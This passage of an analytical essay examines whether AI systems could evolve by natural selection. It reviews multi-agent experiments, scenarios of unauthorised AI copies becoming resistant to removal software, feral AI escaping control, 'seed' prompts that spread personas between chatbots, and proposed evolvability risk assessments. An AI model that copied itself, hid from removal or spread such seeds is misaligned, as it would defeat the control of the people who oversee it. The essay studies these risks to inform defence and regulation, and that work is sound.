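That is too much to conclude from one run, which also used a smaller grid, had fewer turns and let agents send messages. Offspring did inherit a slightly altered average of their parents' attributes, such as strength and speed, but only three were born, too few for selection to have much effect. The lack of attacks more likely reflects how the model responded to a prompt about choosing mates. Pasichnyk partly accepts this and calls the model's training a kind of "genetic memory".

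Other experiments have built in more inheritance:

| Experiment | What successors inherit | What determines who has successors |
|---|---|---|
| Pasichnyk's mate-choice run | Altered average of parents' attributes | Proposals and acceptances |
| *TerraLingua* | Altered copy of the parent's personality scores | Survival and reproduction in a simulated world |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Choice of model and attitude | Simulated users who imitate successful ones |
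| Pilgrim and colleagues' market | Altered copy of a system prompt | Profit and bankruptcy |

*TerraLingua* (2026) ran for up to 3,000 steps with agents that lived for at most 100, so a population that survived to the end had passed through at least about 30 generations. Agents' personality scores ranged from −1 to 1, and each score had a 50% chance of changing at every birth, typically by about 0.3. Over ten generations, chance alone could easily shift a score by about 0.67. Researchers therefore need several runs to distinguish selection from chance, and *TerraLingua* used five for each set of conditions.

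In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users imitated others whose AI assistants did well. The process is closer to breeding by many people than to self-copying, because the users decide which assistants spread.

The clearest evidence of selection comes from Pilgrim and colleagues, who traced each agent's ancestry. In eight of the ten runs of their market that charged for tokens, which reduced accuracy, every agent at the end descended from a single one of the original 20. This never happened when the researchers removed agents at random. On average, the most successful line made up 93% of the final population in the market, compared with 32% under random removal. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Vallinder and Hughes had no random comparison in their study of cooperation. Some of the changes in that study may therefore have come from how the models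 rewrote strategies, without selection.

Pilgrim's agents acted out their prompts, and the prompts evolved. Both explanations can be true, as long as an inherited text affects how often it is copied. But in all four experiments the simulation did the copying and supplied the computing power, so none of them tested whether agents could sustain a population on their own.

### Resistance to eradication

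In the "ecosystem" scenario of Müller and colleagues, the environment determines fitness. An AI system would leave more successors if it were better at getting computing power, copying itself or avoiding removal. The researchers say, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that such systems might be dangerous long before they exceeded human intelligence, just as bacteria and viruses do great harm without any intelligence.

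Müller and colleagues also argue that trying to eradicate these systems would make them harder to eradicate, just as antibiotics have made bacteria harder to kill. Suppose a million copies of a program are running without permission, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from removal software. The software deletes 99.9% of the others, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and all 100 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 0.01% to 9%. If the survivors multiply back to a million and defenders use the same software again, 99% of the remaining copies will be hidden.

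This requires variation in how well copies hide. If all the copies are identical, the software will work equally well on each of them, and the survivors will be no better at hiding than the rest. Defenders can also change their methods. A new antibiotic takes years to develop, but a security company may be able to study the surviving copies and update its software within days. Using several methods at once also helps. If one copy in a million can evade the first method, and one in a million can evade a second, unrelated method, only about one in a trillion can evade both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs for the same reason.

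### Computer viruses and feral AI

Boudry accepts that AI systems will probably escape human control, by accident or because someone releases them, and that it would be hard to remove every copy. He expects a long arms race to follow, but doesn't think it would end civilisation. He points out that computer viruses and worms, some of which alter their own code, have been spreading since the 1980s with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet. Each new virus gives attackers an advantage until defenders learn to recognise it. He expects docile AI systems to help people hunt down feral ones.

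The history of computer viruses is reassuring about software that copies itself, but less so about software that evolves. Ray wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms could copy themselves but probably could not evolve, and Boudry and Friederich treat viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection. Most viruses also have only the methods their programmers gave them, whereas an AI agent might work out a new method when its first one failed. Defenders will have better AI too, so it is unclear which side will benefit more.

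Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that predators rarely kill all their prey. But parasites usually depend on their hosts, whereas AI systems might eventually stop depending on people. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, AIs drove people to extinction only when they could restore themselves after a disaster. Boudry notes one exception, that our ancestors helped to exterminate several species of large animals in the late Pleistocene, but he replies that those animals had no comparable intelligence on their side, whereas people would have domesticated AI. This defence works only if the domesticated systems are capable enough and remain under human control.

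Müller and colleagues also compared AI with COVID-19, asking whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. Müller and colleagues replied that they agreed AI evolution might only be beginning. They had meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have reduced the danger through stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that regulation could have prevented the pandemic, or that anyone can foresee every way feral AI could arise.

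### What is still missing?

In tests, some AI models have been able to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues say that this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, although the ability itself did not evolve. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition for computers to evolve into humanity's successors. They would have to replicate themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. An AI that improves itself but leaves no copies does not meet this condition.

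To evolve by natural selection, a self-copying system would first need heritable variation, which exact copying does not produce. Agents could acquire it by rewriting their prompts, collecting different memories or adjusting their parameters, if later copies kept the changes.

The population would also need **sustained resources**. Every copy uses processors and electricity, and people own nearly all of both. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.8 further copies before someone shuts it down. After ten generations, a population of 1,000 will fall to about 107. If the average is 1.5, a single copy will become about 58 in the same number of generations. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without catching every copy, as long as they keep the average below one. This makes Müller and colleagues' point about resistance less bleak. But a variant with an average above one could appear before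 the population dies out.

Finally, evolution takes **many generations**, though the number depends on the trait. A system could lose a safety restriction in only one change, but Boudry thinks it could take millions of rounds of selection to produce a system with drives of its own. The 114 generations that a rare line needed to catch up in Lo and Zhao's example would take less than four months at one generation a day, but more than 28 years at one every three months.

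AI systems have also become more like organisms in broader ways, growing more complex and starting to work in teams. In a discussion of Müller's paper, Open Forum cautions that such changes also occur in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition.

### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system could become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines five properties:

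- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without people
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later versions
- how it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, profit or success at avoiding removal
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

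The combination of properties matters more than any one of them. Pilgrim's simulated market had automatic copying, inherited prompts, variation and selection, but the agents could only submit answers to arithmetic problems. An ordinary company might have agents with long memories and internet access but let only its staff start new ones. The company would come much closer to Müller's ecosystem if it let the agents start copies of themselves and pay for the computers to run them.

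Rana and Singh would forbid AI systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require isolated environments, independent records of risky actions, and tests of whether a system still obeys shutdown commands in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are clear, but most are not the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh call for. One possible measure is the average number of unauthorised copies that each copy produces in a controlled test. Regulators could set the limit well below one, to leave a margin for variants that copy themselves more successfully and for conditions the test did not include.

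### Do AI personas already spread like parasites?

Some people argue that certain texts, though not AI models themselves, already spread between chatbots without developers' control. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopt in long conversations. These personas talk about spirals, consciousness and their own awakening. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found many users who posted texts on behalf of their chatbot's persona. Some were "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others were "spores", which recorded a particular persona so that someone could restore it later, sometimes in another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, they worked about half the time.

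The comparison with a virus is reasonable up to a point, since a persona text needs a chatbot to express it and a person to post it, just as a virus needs a cell's machinery to copy it. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas started projects, such as spreading these texts, in about 30% of cases. One user joked that people were becoming "copy and paste bots". Lopez thinks most of the personas harm their users by reinforcing false beliefs, though some seem harmless or even helpful.

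However, personas can look alike without one descending from another. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. Most cases began with that model, so many users may have got similar personas from it independently. People also choose to post the texts, perhaps because they believe the persona is conscious and want to help it. These many people would be acting as breeders, and their selection would be mostly unconscious in Darwin's sense, but not blind.

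Neither Lopez nor CivAI measured whether some versions of a seed spread more than others because of their wording. Researchers could test this by tracing copies of the same seed and checking whether people repost altered versions more often than the original. *Persona Parasitology* notes that accounts of the personas have been mainly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. A parasite that passes easily between strangers can survive while doing more harm to its host than a parasite that depends on the host's survival. If the comparison holds, seeds that spread widely should tend to harm users more than spores that people keep for their own use. Evidence of this pattern would strengthen the comparison, especially if researchers could also rule out effects of the underlying model.

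### Must a fully autonomous AI evolve?

Some AI safety writers go further and argue that any AI able to survive without people would eventually evolve in ways that kill us, even if it had no rivals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI's hardware wears out, so an AI that survives without people must make its own replacement parts.
2. Even a single AI therefore consists of a changing population of parts, which contain many pieces of code.
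3. The parts and code vary, and some variants have effects that help them to last longer or spread.
4. These variants become more common, whether or not the AI intended it.
5. No control system inside the AI can predict and correct all of these effects.
6. Over time, the AI changes the world to suit its hardware, which needs very different conditions from living things.

The argument avoids one common objection to Hendrycks, because it doesn't require competing agents. Selection can act among parts of a whole, as it does among the cells of a tumour. But the third and fourth steps show that there will be some selection, not how much. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Metzger.

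An AI could also resist such changes by keeping several copies of its central code and comparing them regularly. Defenders of the argument accept that this would catch simple copying errors, but they reply that an autonomous AI has to keep learning, so it constantly produces new code that has no correct original to compare with. A system that checked the new code might also develop faults, so it would need another system to check it.

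Checks don't have to be perfect, however. In terms of the Price equation, an AI can keep the average of a trait steady if its corrections are as large as the effect of selection. The argument works only if corrections must always fall short, but it includes no measurement of either quantity. Similarly, cells in the human body divide and mutate throughout life, and selection among them sometimes causes cancer, but most bodies suppress it for decades. An AI might do better, because it could inspect its parts and replace them from a stored design. It could also let its knowledge change while keeping its goals fixed.

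The timescale is doubtful as well. Some defenders predict human extinction within a few hundred years, partly because energy use has grown exponentially for about a thousand years. They calculate that if this growth continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This is better evidence that the growth has to stop than that AI will evolve, since nothing could keep building and powering computers on such a planet. If selection inside a well-designed AI took millions of years to have a noticeable effect, it would matter far less than the AI's original goals.
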